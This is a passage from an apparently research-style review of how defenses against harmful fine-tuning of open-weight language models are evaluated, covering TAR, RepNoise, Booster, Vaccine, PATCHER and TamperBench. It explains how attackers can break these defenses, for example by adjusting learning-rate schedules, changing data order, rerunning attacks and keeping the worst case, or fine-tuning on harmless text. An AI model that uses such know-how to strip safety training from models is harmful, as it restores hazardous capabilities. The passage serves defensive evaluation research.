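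TAR was also sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage of training. One of the original attacks succeeded in only some runs, but changing only the schedule made it succeed consistently.

Even without an attack, the first TAR checkpoint's accuracy depended on the prompt format. It scored near 25 percent when Qi and colleagues used the standard question format and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When they put the same questions into Llama's chat format and read the answer from the full response, accuracy rose above 45 percent. The model had kept more of the knowledge than the standard test showed. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material in the data meant to preserve the model's general abilities. They removed it and trained a second checkpoint, which no longer had the weakness. Qi and colleagues used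 the second checkpoint for their main results, at the developers' request.

### Why an attack on TAR can fail

Some of the original attacks do fail against TAR in some runs, and Qi and colleagues examined the training curves to find out why. During the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss spiked. They suspect that these updates damaged the model so badly that it could not recover the hazardous knowledge. The schedule that made the attack reliable keeps the early updates small. It largely removed the spike, and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero.

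If they are right, this would also help explain why the seed has such a large effect. When training is close to breaking down, a slightly different order of examples can determine whether the model recovers or collapses. The results would then fall into two groups, as RepNoise's scores do, and an average of two or three runs would depend mostly on how many of them collapsed.

Tamirisa and colleagues interpret similar curves as evidence that TAR's training objective works as intended. They designed TAR to keep the model's predictions as random as possible during fine-tuning on hazardous text. In one attack, the predictions stayed close to maximum randomness for about 200 steps, with nearly equal probability on each of about 128,000 tokens.

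The two interpretations are compatible. Disrupting the attacker's training may be a legitimate defense, but it works only until the attacker stabilizes the training. Qi and colleagues estimate that the attack with the new schedule needs no more computation than the original.

A failed attack can therefore mean that the defense held or that the training broke down. Evaluators can check whether the loss fell and whether the attacked model kept its general abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, accuracy in other subjects was also low. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. But the low accuracy suggests that many of the failed attacks left the model broadly damaged, rather than lacking only the hazardous knowledge.

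Some of the damage to the TAR model was present before any attack. In tests by Qi and colleagues, TAR's second checkpoint solved 4.8 percent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It also complied with ordinary harmful requests more often than the original model, 18.8 percent of the time compared with 4.3 percent on one test set.

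The RepNoise and TAR teams both described their methods as removing harmful information. If the methods did so, training on unrelated, harmless text should not bring it back. But when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the kind of general biology text that the defense was supposed to leave alone, its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. The defenses probably made the information harder to reach without erasing it.

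### An average over 28 attacks

The first TAR paper's main table gave the mean result over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues object that these attacks were far from independent. Twenty of them used the same biology dataset with different optimizers, learning rates or batch sizes, so that dataset had 71 percent of the weight in the mean. Only two used LoRA adapters, and both largely broke the defense.

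In a hypothetical test, 26 attacks leave accuracy at 30 percent and two raise it to 65 percent. Those two raise the mean only to 32.5 percent, but an attacker who can choose freely would use one of them and get 65 percent. Adding more weak attacks to the test would lower the mean and make the same defense look better.

Tamirisa and colleagues had reported the LoRA results themselves, and the revised paper shows every attack separately in a figure. They argue that a large set of attacks helps measure gradual progress, since a defense that resists 20 attacks is better than one that resists five. This is reasonable for research, and it can guide improvements. When they added one type of attack to TAR's training, accuracy after attacks of that type fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent, and the mean over all attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2. But developers can only add attacks to the training before release,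 and afterwards an attacker can look for a type they left out.

The revised paper's main result is still a mean, now over 26 attacks, two of which use LoRA. Each attack's result is also an average over three seeds. If three runs scored 27, 27 and 62 percent, the average would be 39 percent, which looks like partial resistance, but the attacker would have a model that scores 62 percent. The mean doesn't measure the risk of accidental damage either, because variations on a deliberate attack are weak evidence of what ordinary customers do.

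### The case for the defenders

Both teams acknowledged limits to their methods. Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise failed at a higher learning rate with 10,000 examples, where its score reached 0.74, and against harmful questions from a different source. They said it was sensitive to its hyperparameters and warned against treating it as a comprehensive defense. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that TAR increases the initial effort an attack requires, but that attackers can eventually get around it.

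These warnings cover only part of what the re-evaluation found. The RepNoise paper reported a weakness at a learning rate higher than those in its main results, but Qi and colleagues broke the defense at rates where those results showed success. Only the paper's appendix on seeds pointed to that problem. The TAR paper had reported the weakness to LoRA, but its claim about 5,000 steps did not hold when the data order changed.

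Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses may still make attacks harder in some cases. How much harder depends on how often an attack succeeds. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, and so five times the computation. One 1,000-step attack on TAR takes roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ operations by their estimate. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each of the four GPUs they used, that is about nine minutes, so five runs would take less than an hour. The better schedule removes most of this extra computation. An attacker would still need the time and skill to find that schedule, which could stop a casual attacker but probably not a determined one.

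Five runs also give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. If one of five succeeds, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 0.5 to 72 percent. If none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 45 percent (a one-sided 95 percent limit). The reruns are therefore much better evidence that the two defenses can fail than of how often they do. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst run over several seeds, and later evaluators have also searched over attack settings.

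TAR also did relatively well in a more recent comparison, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026). It was substantially more resistant than the undefended model or SEAM, another defense, but the most effective attack against it still succeeded 62 percent of the time.

### Two defenses out of dozens

The re-evaluation refuted two claims of durability, but it did not produce a new ranking. Qi and colleagues did not repeat the attacks on Vaccine or the other methods that RepNoise had outperformed. With shuffled data, those methods might also do worse than their published scores, and RepNoise might still outperform them on average. TAR's developers repeated their comparison with several seeds, and TAR kept its lead.

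Two failures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. If Qi and colleagues had picked two defenses at random and both had failed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of defenses that fail would run from 16 to 100 percent. They instead picked defenses with unusually clear claims, which are easier to test and refute. The two methods are also similar, since TAR's first stage pushes the activations for hazardous text toward random vectors, much as RepNoise does for harmful text. Lisa, which controls the fine-tuning itself, could respond quite differently to a change of seed.

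The faults in the code may be more widespread than the weaknesses in the designs of RepNoise and TAR. A fixed data order, a library that overrides the seed, or a loss that includes padding could affect the evaluation of any defense, and none would be visible in a table of results.

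## How attack settings and training length change the ranking

### Settings the attacker chooses

Qi and colleagues turned an unreliable attack on TAR into a reliable one by changing only the learning-rate schedule. For open-weight models, averaging results over several schedules, as an evaluator might over seeds, would be a mistake, because an attacker can test each schedule on the released model and has no reason to keep one that fails. The same applies to the learning rate, the number of steps, the data and the prompt format.

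Let H(D, a, s) be the harmfulness score after an attack on defended model D with settings a and seed s. Against a deliberate attacker, the relevant quantity is

max over a of [average over s of H(D, a, s)]

where a covers all settings that the attacker can afford and that leave the model useful.

The most damaging attack settings may differ between defenses, so running one identical attack against all of them can be unfair. For example, a defense that breaks only at low learning rates will look strong in a comparison that uses a single high one. A fair comparison requires an equally thorough search for damaging settings against each defense.

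### TamperBench's attack sweeps

Hossain and colleagues ran such a search on 21 models with nine attacks. Two fine-tune on harmless text and represent accidental damage. Six fine-tune on harmful data in different forms, such as French translations. The last one optimizes the numerical input that the model receives in place of words, without changing the weights.

An automatic optimizer ran 40 trials for each combination of fine-tuning attack and model, for a total of 6,720 attack runs. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the schedule, the prompt template and, where the attack used an adapter, the adapter's size. The optimizer did not tune the input attack because a run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so that attack's scores are further from a true worst case.

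Hossain and colleagues then discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its MMLU-Pro accuracy and reported the most harmful of the rest. After this selection, most defenses scored within 0.04 of the undefended baseline on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale.

The released TAR checkpoint was a clear exception. Its StrongREJECT score averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to one of the benchmark's two judges. But it answered only 18 percent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, while the other released checkpoints scored at least 40 percent. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a model that answers everything badly gets a lower score even when it complies.

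### What the best of 40 trials measures

The reported score comes from the winning trial. Hossain and colleagues don't describe rerunning its settings with new seeds, so the score reflects both good settings and the luck of one run.

Suppose the seed alone gives scores a standard deviation of 0.03, in line with the studies of ordinary safety training. If all 40 settings were equally damaging, the highest-scoring run would be about 0.065 above their true mean, because the largest of 40 normal draws is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. In a wide search, most settings are much weaker than the best ones, so the excess is smaller. If only five settings were similarly damaging, it would be about 0.035.

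The undefended baseline goes through the same selection, so much of this excess cancels in a comparison. The difference between the two selected scores still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.028. The sweeps are still good evidence that most of these defenses add little protection, since a large effect would have stood out, but they can't rank defenses whose scores differ by 0.04 or less.

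An attacker can exploit some of this luck by keeping a model that a particular data order happened to make unusually harmful. Luck in the test prompts or the judge's scoring raises only the measured harmfulness. Evaluators could separate the two kinds of luck by retesting the model that scored as most harmful on new prompts. They could also estimate the average effect of its settings by repeating the attack with several new seeds.

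The search may also favor models that lose utility easily. The optimizer maximized harmfulness alone, and the utility limit was applied only afterwards. If the most harmful settings also destroy a model's utility, the optimizer keeps returning to them, and few of the 40 trials meet the limit. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the most harmful full fine-tuning attack on ReFAT, another released defense, cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40 percent to zero. Such a model may look safer than it is because the search tests fewer settings that meet the limit. Including the loss of utility in the optimizer's objective would reduce this problem.

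### A utility limit close to its own error

The benchmark measures MMLU-Pro accuracy on 560 questions. At 45 percent accuracy, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/560), or 2.1 points, and the limit of 10 percent allows a loss of 4.5 points. A trial with a true loss of 6.6 points should fail, but it passes about one time in six. The error could be larger because the loss is the difference between two scores. If both scores come from the same questions and the attack changes whether the answer is correct on one question in five, the standard error of the loss is about 1.9 points, so such a trial would pass nearly as often.

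Such errors tend to raise the reported harmfulness. A wrongly accepted trial with too much damage can become the new maximum, while a wrongly rejected trial often has a close substitute among the other 39.

Because the limit is relative, it shrinks for models that the defense has already damaged:

| Accuracy before the attack | Allowed loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (typical undefended model) | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
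| 18% (released TAR checkpoint) | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 8% (two rebuilt defenses on Llama-3-8B) | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

The two rebuilt defenses are T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that protects selected layers, and CTRL, which rewrites the training data. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model with 8 percent accuracy does no better than guessing. At that level, chance largely determines which trials count, and an attacker would have little use for the result. An absolute floor, such as 90 percent of the undefended model's accuracy, would make clear that the defense itself had already caused all the accuracy loss allowed.

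The earlier version of the benchmark used only 140 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points, almost as large as the limit. The choice of limit also mattered in that version. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10 to 20 percent, the harmfulness of four models rose by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. One of them was Llama-3-8B with Triplet, the defense named as the leading one in that version.

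### Different attack data

The sweeps leave the attack data fixed, although an attacker can change that too. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares defenses under three sources of harmful data. It introduces PATCHER, which simulates a fine-tuning attack of several hundred steps and reuses the resulting change in the weights for many defense updates. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and attacks that update all the weights, with five seeds each. These are the percentages of 200 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set that drew a fully harmful answer, with standard deviations:

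| Method | BeaverTails attack | PKU-SafeRLHF attack | Toxic-DPO attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (undefended) | 58.6 ± 2.4 | 66.6 ± 1.2 | 71.1 ± 3.2 |
| Vaccine | 71.7 ± 3.2 | 72.3 ± 1.8 | 71.1 ± 1.7 |
| Booster | 63.9 ± 6.6 | 66.5 ± 6.6 | 67.9 ± 3.8 |
| TAR | 93.5 ± 0.0 | 91.0 ± 0.8 | 92.8 ± 0.5 |
| PATCHER | 26.5 ± 0.4 | 47.8 ± 6.1 | 57.3 ± 3.5 |

Booster does worse than the undefended model under the first attack, ties with it under the second and does better under the third. The first and last gaps, 5.3 and 3.2 points, are both less than twice their standard errors, so these differences could be noise. But on a test set of BeaverTails prompts, Booster is more harmful than the undefended model under all three attacks, by 8.0 points under the PKU-SafeRLHF attack (standard error 1.4). Huang and colleagues had tested Booster against the more restricted adapter attacks.

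PATCHER comes first in every column, but its lead over the next-best method falls from 32 points to 11. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the lead falls from 38 points to 5. PATCHER's simulated attacks used BeaverTails data, so the BeaverTails attack resembles what it trained on. A paper that tested only the BeaverTails attack would have ranked the methods correctly but greatly overstated PATCHER's lead.

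The table also adds to the evidence on seeds, which here apparently controlled the attack. Across the nine combinations of attack data and test set, the typical standard deviation was 3.0 points for the undefended model and 5.3 for Booster. The nine combinations are not independent, because each attacked model was evaluated on three test sets, but they suggest a defense can make an attack's outcome less predictable.

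Some evidence suggests that rankings are stable. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) attacked eleven models with four mixes of biological data for 500 steps each, and the best models did well under all four. Every 100 steps, they multiplied safety (the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions) by capability (average accuracy on three general tests). The final score, which averages this product over the attack, ranged from 0.145 to 0.358, and halving the batch size changed Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 0.022.

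The large gaps are stable, but the small ones may not be. The best defense in the comparison, latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B, scored 0.321, while the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Batch size alone had an effect more than four times as large as that gap.

TAR looks much safer than the undefended model in Hossain and colleagues' sweeps, but it comes last of the eleven once the score includes capability, because its capability was so low. In the PATCHER comparison, it is more harmful than no defense. These results come from different checkpoints, base models and kinds of harmful behavior, so TAR's position in each depends partly on the setup, and probably also on how carefully each team tuned it.

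### Longer attacks

Evaluators also disagree about how long an attack should last. Counting repeats, Huang and colleagues' default attack on Booster includes 2,000 harmful examples, the default attack on PATCHER includes 1,600, and the attack that Zloczower and colleagues used includes 27,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous text, lists the longest attack in each earlier paper it found, but warns that such comparisons are rough because models, data and batch sizes differ. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

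Zloczower and colleagues studied training length on its own. They first classified fifteen defenses by the kind of attacker each was designed to resist. Vaccine, for example, was designed for small, bounded disturbances, and Booster and TAR for short attacks. SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that undoing this also damages its general ability. Nothing enforces these protections after release, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that enough training would overcome them.

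One study tested six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attack lasted 3,375 steps at one of three learning rates, and the model was scored at 21 points along the way. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average.

A defense could prevent most of the damage and still show an increase, so the comparison with the undefended model is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of each score could be as large as 0.016, so the final order of the six is not meaningful. Any lead that a defense had early in the attack was gone after three epochs of training.

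VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that fine-tuning tends to erase, was the exception on Zephyr-7B, where its score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. The defended model was also less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on a set of general questions compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, VAA's score peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as the model lost ability. Its rank there could depend on when the evaluator stops training, and an attacker could keep an earlier checkpoint.

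Every run used seed 42 for both the defense and the attack, and the training program repeated one shuffled order of the data in each epoch. Using a single seed and data order hardly weakens the general finding, since the results of all 72 runs agree. It matters more for VAA on Zephyr. VAA's resistance at three learning rates is encouraging, but RepNoise also resisted several attacks until someone changed the data order.

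The intermediate scores are a poor guide to shorter attacks. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, and 15 of the 21 measurements fall within that period. The learning rates through step 331 add up to the equivalent of only about 163 steps at the peak rate. An attacker who planned to stop at step 331 would raise the learning rate faster and probably do more damage. A defense that seems to hold for 300 steps in these runs may therefore fail much sooner against such an attack.

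*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives a mathematical reason why defenses based on short simulated attacks might fail under long ones. The defender needs to know how a change to the released weights would affect safety after T real attack steps, but estimates this from t simulated ones. For small learning rates and smooth losses, the relative error of the resulting gradient is at most about

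η · [M₁·T + M₂·G·(T − t)]

where η is the learning rate, M₁ and M₂ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The bound grows with the length of the real attack, and it grows faster when the simulation does not keep up.

The experiments fit this only loosely. Against attacks of 2,000 steps, PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and much more with 300, although the extra 250 steps close just 13 percent of the gap between the simulated and actual attack lengths. Increasing the simulation beyond 300 steps brought smaller gains. The formula gives an upper limit on the error but doesn't predict its actual size, so an evaluator can't use it to determine how long a given defense will last.

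Delaying an attack's success may still be useful. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Their score averages over the whole attack, so a later failure improves it, but the result depends on the attack length they chose. Over 500 steps, the first model is safe for 80 percent of the time and the second for 10 percent. Over 5,000 steps, the figures are 8 and 1 percent. A company that limits how long its customers can train should look at the early part of the attack. For open weights, the score after the longest attack the attacker can afford is more relevant, and a few thousand steps of fine-tuning are cheap.

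### Average and worst case

Even when the attack settings and training length are fixed, the ranking can depend on how the evaluator summarizes the runs. Suppose defense A scores 0.35 in every run, while defense B scores 0.10 in four runs out of five and 0.75 in the fifth. B's mean is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.23, so B looks better than A by this measure.

An attacker who can repeat the attack keeps the most harmful model. If a single run succeeds with probability q, the probability of at least one success in k independent runs is

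1 − (1 − q)^k

For B, q is 0.2, so the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. B's expected worst score is therefore 0.33 × 0.10 + 0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.54.

| Attack runs | Chance that B fails at least once | B's expected worst score | A's worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
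| 10 | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The ranking reverses at the third attempt. RepNoise's scores in its developers' three-seed test resemble B's.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about image classifiers that add random noise to their inputs as a defense. A classifier that resists one attempt with probability p resists N independent attempts with probability p^N, whereas a classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time. The paper therefore recommends fixing the noise. A developer who releases weights cannot do this, because the randomness comes from the attacker's own training.

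The formula assumes that q is the same in every run, which is reasonable for repeated attacks on one checkpoint but can mislead when q is an average over several builds of a defense. If half of the builds never fail and the other half fail in 40 percent of runs, the average q is again 0.2, and the formula gives 0.67 for five attacks. But five attacks on a randomly chosen build succeed at least once with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.46. Applying the formula to each build separately and then averaging the results avoids this error.

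A small evaluation can easily miss a rare failure. If an attack succeeds in 5 percent of runs, an evaluator who runs five seeds has only a 23 percent chance of seeing it succeed, and would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance. The same calculation applies to a search over settings. If damaging settings make up 5 percent of the search space, 40 random trials have an 87 percent chance of including at least one.

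For accidental harm, the mean is the right summary. Evaluators should average over settings that ordinary customers would use, and B is the better choice. A company with 1,000 such customers would still want to know the failure rate, since B would leave about 200 of them with a model that scores 0.75. For a determined attacker, the expected worst score over k runs is more suitable, where k is the number of runs the attacker could carry out. This score always rises with k, so evaluators can compare two defenses only if they attack both the same number of times.

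Averages over different attacks can hide just as much, as they did for TAR. In the earlier version of Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, Triplet lowered the average score over the malicious attacks by 0.25 relative to the undefended model, but the score under the most damaging attack by only 0.01. Triplet would therefore do little against an attacker who tries every method, even though it would substantially hinder one who picks a method at random.

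## How unequal tuning of defenses creates winners

Defenses have settings too, such as the strength of Booster's penalty. Researchers who propose a new defense have usually tried several settings for it on the models and data in their paper, but they often run rival methods only at the values their developers published. Those values come from other models, safety data and attacks, so a rival can lose because its settings fit badly, even if the idea behind it is just as good.

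### The expected best of several trials

The tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try for a method before they report its best result. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) gave a formula for how the best result depends on this budget. Suppose a team draws n settings at random and keeps the one with the highest score. All n trials score v or less with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of a single trial. The expected best score is therefore

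Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

summed over the possible scores v. With harmfulness scores the best trial is the lowest, so the formula becomes

Σ h · [P(H ≥ h)ⁿ − P(H > h)ⁿ]

A team can use its saved trial results to estimate these probabilities and compute the expected best result for any smaller budget without further training. In one example from Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, a simple text classifier beat a neural network at budgets of up to ten trials but lost at larger ones.

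Suppose two defenses are equally good, with harmfulness scores that are roughly normally distributed across reasonable settings, each with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4 points. The developers of one try 16 settings for their own method and one for the rival. The lowest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so they report about 13 for their method and 20 for the rival, a 7-point lead that comes entirely from the extra tuning.

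| Trials | Expected improvement over one trial |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 4.1 points |
| 8 | 5.7 points |
| 16 | 7.1 points |
| 40 | 8.6 points |

Some of this lead may also be luck. If the settings contribute a standard deviation of 3.2 points and the seed contributes 2.4, the total standard deviation is again 4, and the settings account for 64 percent of the variance. When the developers retrain the winning setting with a new seed, the lead shrinks by about 2.5 points on average, which is the part due to luck. The remaining 4.5 points are a real advantage of a tuned setting over an untuned one, and the rival could gain as much from the same search.

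### Earlier cases in machine learning

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found this problem of unequal tuning in language modeling. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), they tuned old and new designs with the same automatic search. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had appeared to outperform it.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) reported a similar result for image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* With enough tuning and restarts, most variants of the generative adversarial network reached similar scores. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the original.

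In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) studied optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. Some optimizers are more general versions of others and behave almost identically to them at certain settings. When the researchers searched a wide enough range of settings, the more general optimizer never did worse than its special case. Searching a different range could change published rankings.

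Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that searching one range of hyperparameters can support the conclusion that one algorithm beats another, while searching a different range supports the opposite. They recommend accepting a conclusion only if no reasonable search within the budget would contradict it. Giving each method the same number of trials therefore doesn't make a comparison fair if the search range suits one method better.

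Choi, Shallue and colleagues' point about special cases also gives a way to check whether a defense was tuned well. Booster with a penalty of zero is plain safety training, and so is Vaccine with a disturbance of zero. A search that includes values near zero and minimizes harmfulness after the attack should therefore produce a model at least about as safe as the undefended baseline. If a paper finds Booster or Vaccine clearly more harmful than no defense, the defense's settings probably did not suit the test. This check works only if the defended and undefended models had the same safety data and length of training.

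### Published settings on new models

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose a defense that limits, during fine-tuning, the share of safety examples on which the model gets noticeably worse. They compared it with seven other defenses at published settings, including a strength of 2 for Vaccine, and a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 5 for Booster. Half of the attack data was harmful.

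With movie-review sentiment as the harmless task, Qwen-3.5-4B scored as less safe with either defense than with none. The undefended model scored 54.6, Booster 66.5 and Vaccine 68.8, where lower is safer. At the same strength of 2, Vaccine was safer than the undefended model on Qwen-3.5-9B (60.1 versus 67.0) and Llama-3.1-8B (85.1 versus 91.0), so that strength may be wrong for the smallest model.

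The length of safety training is another possible cause. Entesari and Fazlyab trained Vaccine and Booster for 20 epochs, as in the original papers, but used three epochs to train the models for the other methods. They note that the same difference makes it hard to interpret the results of Antibody, a defense that acts both before and during fine-tuning. An undefended model with 20 epochs of safety training would help separate the effect of the method from that of the longer training, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

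Entesari and Fazlyab also tried nine settings of their own method on this model and task, with scores from 30.0 to 35.0. If the nine results are treated as random draws, the formula gives an expected score of 31.6 for one trial and 30.2 for the best of nine, so tuning would gain only 1.4 points. They used a setting that scored 32.0, although six of the others scored lower, so choosing among their own settings gave them no advantage here. The 30-point lead over Vaccine and Booster depends much more on whether those two methods had suitable settings.

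Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, also ran Vaccine, Lisa and Booster at their developers' recommended settings. The attack resembled the one in Booster's original paper. These are the harmfulness scores with movie-review sentiment as the harmless task:

| Method | Booster's paper, Llama-2-7B | Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (undefended) | 33.7 | 67.8 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 61.4 |
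| Lisa | 23.7 | 52.5 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 59.8 |

Booster cut the harmfulness score by 75 percent in its developers' test but by only 12 percent in the newer one, where it fell behind Lisa. Its settings may suit Llama-2 better than Llama-3.1, or the method may work less well on the newer model. Differences in training details between the two tests may also contribute. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without a search over Booster's settings on Llama-3.1.

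Lu and colleagues' own defense keeps the model's internal state on a few harmful questions close to what it was before fine-tuning. They tried six strengths on one of the model-and-task pairs in their main results. A strength of 50 gave a harmfulness score of 5.8, while a strength of 5 gave too little protection. This defense could also look like a failure if another team ran it on a new model that needed a higher strength than the team used.

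However, tuning on one task does not explain its lead. With the strength at 50, it scored 5.1 to 6.2 on three other tasks, and 6.3 and 6.8 on two other model families. On the task used for tuning, the best rival scored 25.9. The lead over that rival is also much larger than the 5 points that six trials would produce in the bell-shaped example.

Developers sometimes report that their method hardly needs tuning. *AsFT* (2025) introduces a defense that penalizes fine-tuning updates outside a direction associated with safety, and reports that penalties from 0.1 to 10 generally work well. Entesari and Fazlyab used a penalty of 1. In their test on school mathematics with Qwen-3.5-4B, AsFT kept harmfulness low, but accuracy was 13.8 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for undefended fine-tuning and 17.0 percent before fine-tuning. The penalty was probably too strong for that task. A range that works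 in the developers' own tests may be too wide elsewhere, and a bad setting can ruin usefulness as well as safety.

### A comparison that tuned its rivals

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the PATCHER paper, tuned hyperparameters for some of the competing defenses. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it tested eight strengths for Vaccine and 16 combinations of step size and penalty for Booster. For Vaccine it selected a strength of 20, ten times the value that Entesari and Fazlyab used. For Booster it selected a step size of 0.02 and a penalty of 10, where the published values are 0.1 and 5. It chose these settings over the published ones, which were included in both searches.

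The search weakened Booster's penalty by 60 percent, a larger change than it looks. For a small step of size α, the drop in harmful loss that Booster penalizes is roughly α times the size of the harmful gradient. The product λ · α therefore measures the penalty's overall strength, and it fell from 0.5 at the published settings to 0.2 at the selected ones. The PATCHER paper also notes that Booster, Vaccine and TAR need careful tuning for each model size to keep training stable.

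Even after this search, models trained with Vaccine were generally more harmful than models with no defense, though its lowest strength, 0.1, should have been close to plain safety training. A search helps a rival defense only if it optimizes the score used in the comparison, and the paper calls the selected strength the best-performing one without specifying the measure. If the search had minimized harmfulness after the attack, it would probably have selected a strength near 0.1.

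TAR got no search. The PATCHER team used its official training recipe but set the number of defense updates to 250, so that the cost of training would be similar to that of the other methods. The resulting models were far more harmful than the undefended ones on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. For Llama-3-8B, the team ran out of memory and used the checkpoint released by TAR's developers, which was safer than the undefended model on two of three test sets:

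| Test set | Undefended Llama-3-8B | TAR developers' checkpoint | Undefended Qwen3-4B | Rebuilt TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.7 | 80.8 | 56.2 | 92.4 |
| BeaverTails | 48.3 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 78.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 91.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 94.0 |

The base models differ, so tuning is only one possible explanation. But one would expect this pattern if TAR's developers knew how to train it well and their recipe did not transfer.

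In its main results, PATCHER reuses each simulated attack for 1,000 defense updates. Reducing this to 200 lowered the share of fully harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 26.5 to 16.6 percent, but training required more computation. PATCHER's reported lead on that test is therefore smaller than it would have been if its settings had been chosen only for the lowest score.

### Repaired settings and two methods called TAR

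Hossain and colleagues mostly used published settings when they rebuilt seven defenses for TamperBench, but two needed changes. SDD had little effect at its published learning rate of 0.0000005, so they raised it fortyfold. CTRL's 50 epochs of training erased much of the model's knowledge, so they cut training to five epochs.

Even then, the Llama models with CTRL did no better than guessing on MMLU-Pro. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data without CTRL's rewriting caused the same damage, so the cause may be the training settings or the data rather than CTRL's central idea.

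Repairs like these help rival defenses, but evaluators usually make them only when something has obviously gone wrong. If bad settings only halve a defense's effect, the result looks plausible and nobody investigates. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by testing most of their implementations in situations where the defense should work. On Llama-2-7B, for example, Booster lowered the post-attack StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03. Such a test can confirm that the code works, but not that the settings suit another model.

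Hossain and colleagues also found two different algorithms under the name TAR. In Tamirisa and colleagues' original version, the simulated attacker takes 64 training steps with AdamW, a standard optimizer. In the version in T-Vaccine's code, which Hossain and colleagues call TAR-V, the attacker takes one step of plain gradient descent. TAR-V lacks the longer simulated attacks that distinguish TAR from Booster, so its results are weak evidence about the original method when a paper reports them as TAR.

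### Default and tuned settings in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested how much tuning matters for Booster and TAR-V on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Besides their usual attack with adapters, they used a weaker one with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data, because several defenses were designed for mild attacks.

They first searched for the weakened attack that did the most damage to each undefended model. Against that fixed attack, they tried 30 combinations of defense settings and kept the one with the lowest harmfulness score. The search covered 12 settings for Booster and nine for TAR-V. They then ran new attack sweeps against the resulting models so that a defense could not win just by fitting one attack.

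Tuning made a large difference in one case and a smaller one in others. Under the weakened attack, these StrongREJECT scores fell:

- from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B
- from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on Llama-3-8B
- from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

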